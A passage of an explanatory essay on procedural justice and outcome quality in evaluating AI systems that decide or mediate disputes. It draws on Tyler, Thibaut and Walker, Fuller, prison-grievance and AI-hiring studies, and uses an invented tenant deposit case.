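# Procedural justice and outcome quality in evaluating AI systems that settle disputes

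## Two standards for judging whoever settles a dispute

Procedural justice is fairness in how someone handles a dispute, rather than in who gets what at the end. Outcome quality is how good the result is: a correct decision on the facts and the law, or an agreement that serves both parties. People have long judged courts, arbitrators and mediators by both standards, which now also apply to AI systems that draft arbitration awards, help judges write their reasons and propose terms to the parties. A judge can meet one standard and fail the other, for example by listening patiently to both sides and then misreading the contract, or by refusing to hear one side and still reaching the right answer. Anyone evaluating an AI system that settles disputes has to decide how much each kind of failure should count.

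In an invented case, a tenant moves out of an apartment and asks for the $1,200 deposit back. The landlord refuses, alleging damage. The tenant has photographs of the rooms dated the day of the move. In this case, the law lets a landlord keep only the cost of repairing damage beyond ordinary wear.

### Who settles disputes, and how

If the tenant sues, the dispute goes to adjudication, in which a third party hears both sides and decides. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes at length the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who thought adjudication was distinctive in letting the people affected participate by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. Arbitration is a form of adjudication in which the parties agree privately, often in a clause of their original contract, to let an arbitrator decide instead of a court. The arbitrator's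 decision, called an award, normally binds them.

Mediation leaves the decision with the parties. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a United Nations treaty on mediated settlements, defines a mediator as a third person who helps the parties towards an amicable settlement while "lacking the authority to impose a solution". In 1975 the social psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker distinguished process control from decision control. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) explains process control as control over the opportunity to present evidence, and decision control as control over the final decision. The tenant has some process control but no decision control in court, and has both in mediation, at least in the sense that nothing happens without the tenant's agreement.

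Any of this can happen in online dispute resolution, where the parties communicate through a platform. UNCITRAL's *Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution* (2016), a non-binding text from the United Nations body for trade law, focuses on low-value cross-border sales and service contracts, where a lawsuit would cost more than the goods. Dennis's presentation on the notes describes a case moving from intake to negotiation between the parties, then to mediation, and possibly to arbitration. A deposit claim filed through a website could follow the same steps.

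A large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text in response to a prompt, can work at each of these points. Judges in Shenzhen, in southern China, have used one in more than 600,000 cases, according to 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), a Chinese business outlet's interview with the legal scholar Liu Zhuang. The system summarises the facts from the pleadings and evidence, identifies the points in dispute and suggests questions for the hearing. The judge then reaches a preliminary decision, the model drafts the reasons for it, and the judge revises the draft. In arbitration, the American Arbitration Association and its international division, AAA-ICDR (2025), offer an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The parties first check how the system has interpreted their submissions. According to an AAA-ICDR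 summary sheet, the system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts a proposed award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. A model acting as mediator would restate each side's position to the other, soften the wording of hostile messages and suggest terms. On an online platform, the same model might also receive and sort the complaint.

Shenzhen and the AAA-ICDR scheme order the work differently, which matters for evaluation. The Shenzhen judge decides before the model writes, so a wrong result starts as the judge's error, though Liu worries, without firm evidence yet, that fluent supporting reasons could entrench a judge's initial mistake. The AAA-ICDR system proposes the result and a person checks it. Both are "AI adjudicators", meaning AI systems that decide a dispute or draft the decision. An "AI mediator" helps parties reach their own agreement and cannot impose one.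 The parties may not always know that a machine has taken part. *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reports that judges in California are testing an AI assistant and that litigants cannot tell whether it is reviewing their case.

### What counts as a good outcome

For an adjudicator, outcome quality means getting the facts and the law right. In the deposit case, the factual question is whether the tenant damaged the apartment, and the legal question is whether any marks go beyond ordinary wear. An adjudicator who overlooks the date on the photographs gets the facts wrong, while one who reads the photographs correctly but charges the tenant for faded paint gets the law wrong. Evaluators can in principle check for both kinds of error, but in real disputes the facts are often lost and competent lawyers disagree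 about the law.

The Singapore Convention on Mediation's *SCM Handbook* describes the mediator's main role as helping the parties to communicate and to reach a mutually acceptable solution by consensus. The mediator has no correct answer to find, so the crudest measure of success is whether the parties sign an agreement. A better measure is what the agreement is worth to each party compared with having no agreement.

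Suppose a tenant claims $1,200 from a landlord, both sides put the tenant's chance of recovering the full amount at 80 per cent, and each would lose $150 in time and fees by going to a hearing. The hearing is then worth 0.8 × 1,200 − 150 = $810 to the tenant and costs the landlord 0.8 × 1,200 + 150 = $1,110. Any payment between those figures leaves both better off than a hearing would, and together they save $300. Now suppose the tenant also needs a reference for the next apartment, which is worth $100 to the tenant and costs the landlord nothing to write. Including it in the settlement raises their combined gain to $400. A mediator who asks what each side needs may discover this, but a simple count of agreements would not distinguish that mediator from one who only pushes the two sides' figures closer together and misses the reference.

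The parties can divide the $400 gain in different ways. A payment of $720 plus the reference leaves the tenant barely better off than a hearing would and gives the landlord nearly all of the gain. Whether that is a worse outcome than an even split depends on what counts as a fair share, which the size of the total gain does not determine.

### What counts as a fair procedure

Most research on the procedural side comes from social psychology and usually uses a list of elements from the psychologist Tom Tyler. In a 2008 article for judges, in Court Review's *Special Issue on Procedural Fairness*, Tyler named four. Voice is the chance to tell one's side, before the decision, to someone who sincerely considers it. Neutrality means deciding by rules, applying them consistently across people and cases, and being open about how they apply. Respect means courtesy and regard for people's rights, including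 details such as telling them where to go and when to appear. Trust is a judgment about the decision-maker's character, based on whether they are sincere and trying to do right by everyone involved.

Tyler also estimated how much each element contributes, using a survey of people in Los Angeles and Oakland about their experiences with the courts. On a scale where 1 would mean that overall fairness ratings rise and fall in step with the element, voice scored 0.55, neutrality 0.49, trust 0.30 and respect 0.28. Voice affected fairness ratings only through the other elements. People who felt heard also rated the court as more neutral, trustworthy and respectful. A survey cannot establish causation, and someone who likes a judge may simply rate everything highly. Still, the pattern is evidence against treating the elements as independent. Trust seems the hardest element to apply to an AI system,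 because it concerns sincerity and care, and people disagree about whether such systems have motives at all.

These surveys measure what people felt. Psychologists often define procedural justice that way. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, a review by Tyler and Avital Mentovich, defines it as the study of people's subjective evaluations of procedures. "Perceived fairness" is the better name for what such surveys measure. Actual process fairness means that the procedure had the properties it should have had, whatever anyone felt about it.

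An older list, from 1980, by the psychologist Gerald Leventhal comes closer to specifying the procedure itself. Tyler defines its six criteria roughly as follows.

| Criterion | What it asks of a procedure | In the deposit case |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment and outcomes across people and over time | The next tenant with equally good photographs fares the same |
| Bias suppression | Safeguards against favouritism and other outside influence | The decider has no dealings with either side |
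| Accuracy | A capacity to produce solutions of objectively high quality | The decider compares the photographs with the alleged damage |
| Correctability | Opportunities to correct unfair or inaccurate decisions | The loser can ask for a review |
| Representation | Involvement of the affected parties in the decision | Each side submits evidence and answers the other's |
| Ethicality | Conformity with general standards of fairness and morality | Nobody tricks a party into an admission |

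Accuracy is on the list, so the two standards overlap. Ordinary people seem to see it the same way. Tyler interviewed 652 Chicago residents in 1984 about recent dealings with the police or the courts, and the quality of the decision was one of seven things that independently shaped whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly. (Consistency, which four earlier studies had found to matter most, was not among the seven, perhaps because a person with one case seldom sees how anyone else's went.)

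Leventhal's accuracy criterion overlaps only partly with outcome quality, because it applies to the procedure rather than the result. If a landlord and tenant toss a coin over $1,200, the money may go to the right person, but that would not make the procedure any more accurate. An evaluator comparing process with outcome must still decide whether to count accuracy under one or the other, to avoid counting it twice. It is more useful to compare the correctness of results with Leventhal's other criteria, because a procedure could meet or fail those at any error rate.

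Those criteria can also conflict. In Tyler's example, a judge who fits each sentence to the offender, hoping to rehabilitate them, will give very different sentences for the same crime. The judge gives up consistency for decision quality, and a single "fairness" score would not show this trade-off.

### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

The value of a fair procedure depends partly on whether a right answer exists independently of it. The political philosopher John Rawls used this distinction in *A Theory of Justice* to define three kinds of procedural justice, which *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, explains. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the just result and a procedure that guarantees it. For example, if one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, each will get at least half by their own estimation.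 In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard but no procedure that guarantees the just result. Rawls's example is the criminal trial, which should convict the guilty and acquit everyone else, but no set of rules can make it infallible. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard. Nobody deserves to win a lottery, for example, but the winner has won justly if each ticket had an equal chance.

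A civil trial is also of the imperfect kind, because the tenant either damaged the apartment or did not, and the hearing can get it wrong. Mediation is closer to the pure kind, since only the parties' free agreement makes $950 the right settlement rather than $980. But a mediated settlement can still be judged by outside standards, such as the law. A tenant who has never heard of the rule on ordinary wear might willingly settle for $200, and most people would think something had gone wrong. The unwritten reference in the earlier example provides another outside standard, since a deal without it misses a possible gain however fairly the mediator behaved.

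On the imperfect model, a procedure is only as just as the results it produces, so an AI adjudicator that made fewer mistakes than human judges would be the more just procedure, even if it decided without hearing anyone. Fuller, by contrast, holds that whatever destroys the meaning of the parties' participation destroys the integrity of adjudication itself. Chen and colleagues observe that, if so, a machine unable to respond to reasons cannot adjudicate at all. In most cases the two views lead to the same recommendation, because hearing people is also how a decider learns the facts; a tenant with no way to submit photographs is more likely to lose wrongly. The views differ when a hearing would not change the result, as when a system already holds every relevant document and would return the $1,200 whether or not the tenant spoke. On the results-only view, the tenant loses nothing by not being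 heard, whereas Fuller would say that the tenant has not had an adjudication. Experiments on whether people accept a bad result more readily after a fair process can help show the practical effects of denying a hearing, but they cannot settle whether denying one is wrong.

### Statistical fairness and process supervision

Computer scientists usually use "fairness" in a different sense, for formal criteria that compare groups. Demographic parity requires a system to decide in favour of each group at the same rate, so that, for example, younger and older tenants recover their deposits equally often. Equalized odds takes the merits into account by requiring both groups to win equally often among tenants with sound claims, and also among tenants with unsound ones. In symbols, with D = 1 for a decision in the tenant's favour, Y for whether the claim is sound and A for the group, demographic parity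 requires P(D = 1 | A) to be the same for every group, and equalized odds requires the same of P(D = 1 | Y, A) for each value of Y.

Both measures describe a run of decisions, and neither depends on how the system treated anyone along the way. A program that ignored every submission and tossed a fair coin would satisfy both, on average, while denying every tenant a hearing. Conversely, a scrupulous judge will fail demographic parity if one group brings weaker claims. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) relates demographic parity to distributive justice, which concerns who gets what, and argues that formal metrics may miss respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest a decision. Its proposed framework is at an early stage and has no experimental results yet, but the coin-tossing program is enough to show that a system can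 satisfy the metrics without treating people fairly. The statistics are still useful for judging process. If older tenants with sound claims lose more often than younger ones, that is a reason to look for a failure of neutrality.

The other source of confusion is the machine-learning term "process supervision". A developer training a model to reason can reward only its final answer (outcome supervision) or have each intermediate step scored (process supervision). In the deposit case, a scorer would separately mark how the model read the date on the photographs, compared them with the landlord's list of damage, and applied the rule on ordinary wear. Because the "process" here is the model's chain of reasoning, every step could earn full marks even if the landlord never saw the photographs and had no chance to respond to them.

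## Does a fair process make people accept a bad result?

Nearly every decided case has a loser, and losers tend to think they should have won. People accept an unfavourable decision more readily when they think the procedure was fair, which psychologists call the "fair process effect". The psychologist Robert MacCoun, who ran some of the studies himself, reviewed three decades of this work in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005). He found the effect in lawsuits, police stops, tax audits and layoffs, and in most of the industrial countries where researchers had looked for it.

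Accepting a bad result can mean several things. A tenant who loses a deposit claim might tell an interviewer that the result was acceptable, or might decide not to appeal. A tenant ordered to pay for damage might pay without being chased. Fair procedures have a well-documented link with what people say about a decision, a decent link with whether they contest it, and a much weaker link with whether they later obey it.

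### Control over the case and control over the decision

Thibaut and Walker compared procedures by who holds process control and who holds decision control. The parties have both when they bargain, while mediation gives some of the process control to the mediator. In an adversarial trial, each side still assembles and argues its own case. In a purely inquisitorial procedure, an official investigates and then decides, so the parties have neither kind of control.

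In their 1975 experiments, Thibaut and Walker gave American students imaginary conflicts and descriptions of several procedures, leaving out words such as "judge" and "lawyer". A strong majority picked the adversarial procedure as the fairest. Other researchers later found the same preference in European countries whose courts are inquisitorial, so familiarity probably doesn't explain it. In Asian countries, people were split between the adversarial procedure and mediation.

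Thibaut and Walker thought people cared about procedures because fair ones produce fair results. On this "instrumental" account, people who have handed the decision to someone else want control over the evidence because that is their best remaining way to influence the result. A tenant, for example, cannot decide the case but can make sure the judge sees their photographs.

The same research programme also found that when each side had a representative presenting its case, the decision-maker received a more slanted selection of the available facts than when a neutral third party gathered them. Blair Sheppard and Neil Vidmar found in 1980 that adversarial questioning also biased witnesses' answers towards the side that had called them. The procedure people think fairest may therefore be worse at finding out what happened. Thibaut and Walker proposed in 1978 using inquisitorial procedures for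 disputes about the truth and adversarial ones for conflicts of interest. MacCoun doubts that real disputes divide so neatly into these two kinds, and the deposit case supports him, since the landlord and tenant disagree both about what happened to the apartment and about who should bear the cost.

### Speaking when it is too late

In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value having a say only because it might influence the decision. Students did a work task with a target set by an experimenter. Some gave their opinion before the experimenter set the target, others gave it after learning that the target was already fixed, and the rest had no chance to comment.

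Students who spoke before the experimenter set their target rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke. The higher ratings from students who spoke early show that the chance of influence evidently matters. But it cannot explain why students who spoke late rated the procedure fairer than those who never spoke, unless some hoped the experimenter would change the target. Being given a target in a laboratory task is very different from losing a lawsuit, though Robert Folger had already reported in 1977 that having a voice reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve what they got.

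Lind and Tyler offered a different explanation, usually called the relational account. People depend on groups that could exploit or exclude them, so they look for signs of where they stand. A judge who listens and is polite treats litigants as full members of the community, which matters to them whatever the judgment. A judge who reads emails during a tenant's testimony signals that the tenant is not a full member, even if the tenant wins.

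Unlike the instrumental account, the relational account predicts that process will matter more to people who identify strongly with the group, and more when the authority belongs to that group. Experiments and surveys have mostly supported both predictions. Yuen Huo and colleagues found in 1996 that the effect of process was weaker among people who identified strongly with a minority group but weakly with the wider society. People who only wanted to win would have no reason to differ in this way. The relational account also raises the question of whether attention from an AI adjudicator can signal a person's standing, which experiments with AI judges have begun to test.

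Besides relationships, people seem to consider what their words might have changed. Kees van den Bos and Jan-Willem van Prooijen found that being denied a voice felt most unjust when a better result could easily have happened. Linda Skitka's work points to a limit on the effect of a fair process. In an ambiguous criminal case, due process affected whether people thought the verdict fair. But when Skitka and a colleague gave participants independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, the participants considered a conviction unfair however well the trial had gone.

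If Skitka's result carries over to civil disputes, courtesy will do little to make litigants accept an obvious mistake by an AI adjudicator, such as overlooking the date on the tenant's photographs. MacCoun is unsure at what point fair treatment stops helping. Litigants usually feel strongly that they are right, yet they respond to fair treatment in study after study.

### Litigants, arbitration and mediation

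In the 1980s New Jersey tried to clear a backlog of car accident cases by sending claims of up to $15,000 to compulsory arbitration, though either side could reject the award and ask for a trial. But eligible cases took longer to finish, and more of them ended in a hearing. Hardly any had been going to trial before. Most had settled privately, and the share that did so fell from 92 to 45 per cent. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants said that telling their side of the story mattered more to them than winning or keeping costs down.

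MacCoun, who worked on the evaluation, interprets this as litigants "voting with their feet" for a hearing. That may slightly overstate their preference, because the court provided the hearing and some may have attended without actively choosing it. But they could still have settled beforehand, as nearly everyone used to, and about half of them did not.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (1990) reports interviews with people who had been through personal injury cases in three state courts. They considered trials and arbitration hearings fairer than settlements negotiated between the two sides, apparently because a hearing gave their case more respect. Their satisfaction with the outcome was also more closely related to how dignified the process seemed than to how long the case took or what it cost them. *The Perception of Justice* (Lind, MacCoun and colleagues, 1989), the RAND Corporation's report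 on these litigants, concluded that courts would gain more by changing the tone of proceedings than by cutting costs or delay. This is a problem for online dispute platforms, since the usual arguments for them are speed and low cost.

The evidence on mediation is less clear. Litigants in the three state courts viewed settlement conferences, in which a judge encourages the sides to agree, less favourably than trials and arbitration. Wissler's *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* found that earlier studies of small claims courts, where a deposit dispute would normally go, disagreed. Craig McEwen and Richard Maiman reported in 1981 that people who went through mediation were happier with their experience of the court than people whose cases a judge decided, and thought their results fairer. In 1992, John Goerdt found no difference in satisfaction with the process, and only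 plaintiffs preferred the mediated results. Letting the parties keep control of the decision evidently does not guarantee that they will like the procedure.

The most useful numbers come from studies that measured process and outcome together. Lind and three co-authors pooled data in 1993 from litigants in federal courts in nine states who had gone through compulsory arbitration and could accept the award or demand a trial. Tyler and Huo surveyed Californians in 2002 about encounters with legal authorities. The figures below are standardised path coefficients, which estimate how many standard deviations the predicted variable changes when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

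| What the researchers were predicting | Judgments of process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a federal arbitration award | Procedural justice 0.47 | Size of award 0.20 |
| Accepting an authority's decision, California | Trustworthiness 0.46, fair treatment 0.32 | Fairness of outcome 0.09 |
| Complying, California | Trustworthiness 0.12, fair treatment 0.06 | Fairness of outcome 0.07 |

The arbitration result is the most relevant to AI adjudicators because it measures whether people accepted an award with money at stake, rather than what they told an interviewer. The comparison with award size probably overstates the importance of process a little, because the dollar figure is a crude measure of how well someone did. An award of $40,000 would delight one plaintiff and insult another. Even without that comparison, a coefficient of 0.47 is substantial.

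In California, the pattern seen in people's acceptance of decisions almost disappears in their compliance. Tyler and Huo attribute this to force and the fear of punishment, which can produce compliance without acceptance. That is plausible for a binding arbitration award, since a court will enforce it even if the loser thinks the process was unfair.

Process also seems to affect whether disputes start. In 2000, Lind and colleagues interviewed 996 people who had lost their jobs. How the employer treated them during the dismissal was a better predictor of whether they filed a claim than how much money they could expect to win. The researchers estimated that honest and respectful treatment would have saved employers $13,200 per dismissal.

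### Cause or correlation

Nearly all the field evidence consists of correlations among people's self-reports, or between their self-reports and their behavior, so it has the same weakness as Tyler's survey of court users in Los Angeles and Oakland.

An exchange from around 1990 shows how hard it is to tell cause from effect. The political scientist James Gibson found a correlation of 0.42 between thinking an institution's procedures fair and thinking the institution legitimate, and one of 0.15 between thinking it legitimate and accepting its decisions. Perceived fairness and acceptance had almost no direct link (0.05). Gibson saw this as a problem for Tyler and argued that people call a procedure fair because they already consider the institution legitimate. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that if fairness works through legitimacy, the expected link between fairness and acceptance is 0.42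 × 0.15, or about 0.06, which is close to Gibson's 0.05. Their arithmetic is right, but it does not show whether perceived fairness leads to legitimacy or the reverse. MacCoun thinks causation almost certainly goes in both directions.

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep raised the broadest version of this doubt in a 2017 essay on policing. They accepted that people who feel fairly treated tend to see the police as legitimate, and that people who see the police as legitimate tend to obey the law. But they argued that nobody had shown that a policy of treating people more fairly changes those attitudes and then reduces crime. Tyler answered that laboratory experiments and causal studies from other settings, such as workplaces, were enough to go ahead with reform. He largely agreed that direct evidence from policing was scarce, and the remaining disagreement was mostly about how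 plainly to tell police departments that.

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, revisited the question with newer studies. They found encouraging signs that training changes officers' attitudes and that community policing that includes fair treatment improves public opinion of the police. They had not changed their minds about whether fair treatment reduces crime. They argued that people's views of the police come from a lifetime of family, neighbourhood and historical influences, which one polite traffic stop is unlikely to shift, and said this objection went deeper than a call for a randomised trial. They still think fair treatment has social value, whatever its effect on crime.

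Other research is divided. Much like Nagin and Telep, *The Limits of Procedural Justice* finds convincing evidence of an association but little evidence that deliberate efforts at fairness will improve cooperation. By contrast, the London School of Economics thesis *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality* used a randomised trial of policing in Scotland and several randomised online experiments, and concluded that procedural justice mediates the effect of police encounters on how legitimate people think the police are. Researchers at University of Chicago Urban Labs see growing laboratory evidence that fair policing changes perceptions, but think it is unclear how far this extends to real encounters.

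Part of Nagin and Telep's criticism is weaker for civil disputes. Few people have lifelong views about a particular arbitration platform, and a single hearing may be most of what they learn about it. The question is also narrower, because an arbitration provider wants to know whether the loser will accept one award and doesn't need that person to become more law-abiding in general. But the federal arbitration study doesn't establish that respectful treatment causes losers to accept awards, because litigants were not randomly assigned to respectful or brusque arbitrators.

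### Prisoners whose complaints failed

The best-known counterexample comes from California's prisons. Jenness and Calavita (2018), in *It Depends on the Outcome*, interviewed 120 randomly selected men in three prisons and collected details of 217 grievances the men had filed, over matters such as medical care, discipline and lost property. For each grievance, they asked how satisfied the man was with officials' handling of it and with the outcome.

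The men talked overwhelmingly about results. Many were puzzled when asked how a grievance had been handled, since they had just explained that they lost it. One man who had lost his grievance said he was "very unsatisfied" with the outcome. When the interviewer asked about the handling, he laughed and answered, "The same way."

Jenness and Calavita also looked at three concrete features of the procedure: whether there was a hearing, whether officials interviewed the prisoner, and whether they told him the result. The number of these features had no statistically significant relationship with satisfaction with the outcome (p = 0.109). Men who got none of the three were satisfied with the outcome in 10 of 34 cases, compared with 68 of 130 for men who got at least one. This is only weak evidence of a relationship, because the comparison is one of several a reader could pick out after seeing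 the data, and getting more than one feature made no visible further difference.

Jenness and Calavita's figures on how prisoners felt their grievances were handled support procedural justice more than the article's argument does. They write that when a grievance was denied, even prisoners who were satisfied with the handling were unlikely to be satisfied with the outcome, and they give a figure of 25.9 per cent. That figure appears to be a share of all 135 denied grievances, which means the prisoner was satisfied with both in 35 cases. He was dissatisfied with both in another 81 cases, or 60 per cent, which leaves 19. Even if the prisoners in all 19 were satisfied with the handling but not the outcome, 35 of the 54 who were satisfied with the handling, or 65 per cent, would still have been satisfied with a denial.

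Their regression gives a similar answer. It estimates the probability p that a prisoner is satisfied with the outcome from two facts: whether he was satisfied with the handling (M = 1 if so) and whether officials granted the grievance (G = 1 if so). In its simpler form,

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.63 + 3.63M + 4.32G.

Working out p for each combination gives these probabilities.

| | Dissatisfied with handling | Satisfied with handling |
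|---|---|---|
| Grievance denied | 7% | 73% |
| Grievance granted | 84% | 99% |

Winning mattered more than good handling, as Jenness and Calavita say, but among the losers the gap between 7 and 73 per cent is very large. This is only a correlation between two ratings that each man gave in the same interview, and some of the denials may have come with a partial remedy that raised both ratings. Even so, the table suggests that process mattered to at least some of the losers.

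Jenness and Calavita attribute the importance of outcomes to prisoners to the high stakes. They treated medical and disciplinary grievances as the most serious, since these can affect a man's health or his release date. The correlation between winning and satisfaction was 0.746 for these grievances and 0.524 for the rest. In one case they describe, a prisoner who had won surgery on appeal asked for follow-up care because he was in pain. After another round of appeals, officials declared the matter moot because he had died.

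Researchers had found signs of the same thing earlier. In Anne Heinz's 1985 study of plea bargaining, police officers and victims judged the procedure separately from the result, but defendants did not. Jonathan Casper, Tyler and Bonnie Fisher replied in 1988 with a study of convicted felons, in which a severe sentence weakened the effect of fair process but did not remove it.

A prison is also a poor place to look for a fair process that gives bad results. California's corrections department hears complaints against itself, and in 2005–2006 it fully granted 0.2 per cent of the 15,836 that reached the final level. A prisoner who infers from figures like these that the procedure is unfair may be right. The same reasoning would apply to an online platform run by a landlords' association that almost never ordered a deposit returned, however politely it wrote to tenants.

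The effect of a fair process also depends on what is measured, and it has always been weakest for satisfaction with the outcome. Tyler, Rasinski and Kathleen McGraw found in 1985 that the fairness of the outcome explained almost twice as much of the variation in satisfaction as the fairness of the procedure did. Process had stronger effects on what people thought of the authority. A loser can dislike the result and still think well of the judge and decide not to appeal.

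### Job seekers choosing between AI systems

Studies of litigants cannot easily show whether people want procedural protections for their own sake or because they expect mistakes, since researchers cannot vary a real court's error rate. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt varied the error rate of hypothetical systems that screen job applications. They showed 1,919 job seekers in the United States eight pairs of systems each and asked which system in each pair they would rather have judge them. The researchers set every feature of each system at random, including how often it wrongly rejected a qualified applicant (10, 20 or 30 per cent).

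The table gives the average effect of each change on the probability that a job seeker picks the system.

| Change to the system | Effect on the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| A human makes the final decision, instead of the AI alone | +0.272 |
| A human will review a rejection (appeal) | +0.156 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start (opt-out) | +0.129 |
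| The system gives a meaningful explanation | +0.128 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | +0.068 |

Including a human in the decision had about the same effect as eliminating two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. The difference between the two effects was too small to distinguish from zero.

The appeal is the clearest test of the instrumental account. Suppose an appeal overturns half of all wrongful rejections. Among 100 qualified applicants, it would overturn 5 rejections if the system wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them, and 15 if it wrongly rejects 30 per cent. Anyone who values the appeal only because it corrects errors should care about it roughly three times as much with the worse system.

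The job seekers did not become more tolerant of errors when they were offered an appeal. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a change in the appeal's effect as negligible if it was less than 0.05 in either direction across the whole range of error rates. The change was small enough to pass even with a limit of 0.03. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, because the test required the whole 90 per cent confidence interval to fall inside the limit. The opt-out and the bias audit also passed at 0.05.

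The effect of human involvement was 0.285 at the lowest error rate, 0.289 at the middle one and 0.239 at the highest. If people wanted a human mainly to catch the machine's errors, the effect should have risen with the error rate. The researchers do not claim that it falls, because the decline was not significant under a different statistical model.

The researchers conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, which would fit the relational account, but they cannot rule out other explanations. Applicants may have trusted the appeal less at a company whose system made so many mistakes. They may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate.

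A simpler possibility is that people counted each feature as a plus or a minus without working out how the features combined. One result fits this reading. Job seekers slightly preferred a system in which the AI advises a human to one in which the AI screens applicants first and a human chooses from those who remain. A human sees the applications the AI would reject only in the advisory system, so people thinking about error correction should have preferred it more strongly as errors rose, but the job seekers' preference did not change.

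How much of this carries over to disputes depends on the stage. The experiment resembles two companies choosing an arbitration scheme for a contract, before anything has gone wrong. At that point, a scheme in which a human arbitrator revises and issues the award, as in the AAA-ICDR's construction cases, might well attract people who would avoid a fully automatic one with the same error rate. This is a reasonable guess based on evidence from hiring.

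We can learn much less from the experiment about the losing side. None of the job seekers lost anything, so their choices cannot show whether an appeal would have made a rejection easier to accept. The features were also free, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. Job applicants also have no opponent, and wrongful rejection is an error only against them, whereas an adjudicator can err against either side of a dispute. When a tenant uses a right of appeal, the landlord who won the first time has to argue the case again, and the landlord's view of the procedure counts as well.

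Job applicants can also usually apply elsewhere, whereas a tenant whose lease names a particular platform may have no alternative. That tenant might therefore care more about an appeal than the job seekers did, or might care only about winning, as many of the prisoners did. Even among the job seekers, 7.8 per cent doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it. A busy dispute platform may likewise have many users who think it is unfair.

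## Fair treatment and the feeling of fair treatment

People rate a procedure on the parts of it they can see. A tenant who files a deposit claim online knows whether the messages were polite and whether the website accepted the photographs, but usually doesn't know whether the adjudicator, human or machine, looked at them. A procedure can therefore seem more or less fair than it is.

The tenant loses in every version of the case in the table below, and that is the correct outcome. The landlord correctly says that the tenant burned the kitchen counter, but none of the photographs shows the kitchen. The versions differ only in how the case is handled and what the tenant thinks of that handling.

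| | The tenant thinks the process was fair | The tenant thinks the process was unfair |
|---|---|---|
| The process was fair | The adjudicator studies the photographs, lets the tenant answer the claim about the counter, and explains the decision. The tenant is disappointed but feels heard. | The adjudicator does exactly the same. The tenant was sure of winning and decides that nobody looked at the photographs. |
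| The process was unfair | The system never opens the photographs or tells the tenant about the counter. A warm letter thanks the tenant for such careful evidence, and the tenant feels heard. | The system ignores the evidence in the same way and sends one line refusing the claim. The tenant feels ignored, correctly. |

A satisfaction survey measures only whether users felt fairly treated. It cannot distinguish a tenant who got a hearing from one who just got a polite letter, or someone who is upset about losing from someone the system ignored. Two platforms could each report that 80 per cent of users felt fairly treated, even if one opens every file and the other opens none. The platform that opens none could raise its score by sending better letters, without improving its procedure.

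Surveys can still help evaluators decide what to investigate. If half the users of a platform say that nobody read their evidence, evaluators should check whether that is true. They can examine records of what the system did, or change the evidence and see whether the decision changes. They also need a standard for what the procedure should have done, which user ratings cannot provide. The hardest part of setting that standard is deciding whether people are owed a hearing even when it would not change the result.

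### Why a hearing might matter in itself

Some writers on AI assume that a fair process matters apart from its results. Ahn (2026), for example, writes in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* that even a correct outcome is not just if the process was unfair. Someone who cares only about results would want a reason to accept this.

Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, argues that a court exists to guarantee disputants a chance to make their case. He contrasts it with the judge at a livestock fair, who should also be impartial but is free to ignore a farmer who wants to argue for his cow. For the same reason, he says, a judge who sleeps through counsel's arguments has failed at the job, whereas a voter who dozes off during a televised campaign speech has done nothing much wrong.

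The guarantee that people can argue their case also affects what the judge may decide. The judge has to defend the decision on general grounds, since there would be no point in letting people argue before someone who then ignored reasons altogether. A farmer who swaps potatoes for onions, by contrast, only has to say that the trade suited him.

This describes courts well, but a definition can't show that anyone has been wronged. If a platform awarded deposits the way the livestock judge picks a cow, its owner could agree that it wasn't adjudicating and call the service something else. Fuller's argument also needs the premise that people with a claim of right are owed adjudication. Fuller partly supports this premise by observing that someone who says "I have a right to it" appeals to a principle against which others can test the claim. The tenant makes this kind of appeal. But a decider could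 test the claim alone, from the documents, so Fuller's observation doesn't explain why the tenant must take part.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks courts should hear people out of respect for their dignity. A person has a point of view on how a rule applies to their own life, and a court acknowledges it by hearing them. An inspector dealing with a dangerous building doesn't need to do this, because a building has no point of view. The constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe similarly thought that treating someone as a person rather than a thing means at least consulting them about what will happen to them.

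Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, was unconvinced by Tribe. He distinguished "bare harm", such as pain or frustration, from "moral harm", the further injury of being treated unjustly, whether or not the person knows or cares. Defenders of the dignity argument have to show that a faceless decision is unjust as well as unpleasant, and Dworkin thought that statements about treating people as persons were "at best conclusions of arguments, not premises". Lawrence Solum, who discusses this exchange in a 2004 article also called *Procedural justice*, has a similar doubt. Shutting you out of a meeting insults you if you had a right to attend, but the insult cannot be what gave you that right. Equality doesn't establish a right to be heard either, since a platform that hears neither landlord nor tenant treats them equally.

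Solum bases the right on legitimacy instead. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A final judgment claims authority over the loser. The tenant must pay because the court decided so, and not only if the court decided well.
2. Every real procedure makes mistakes, so it will bind some people who were in the right.
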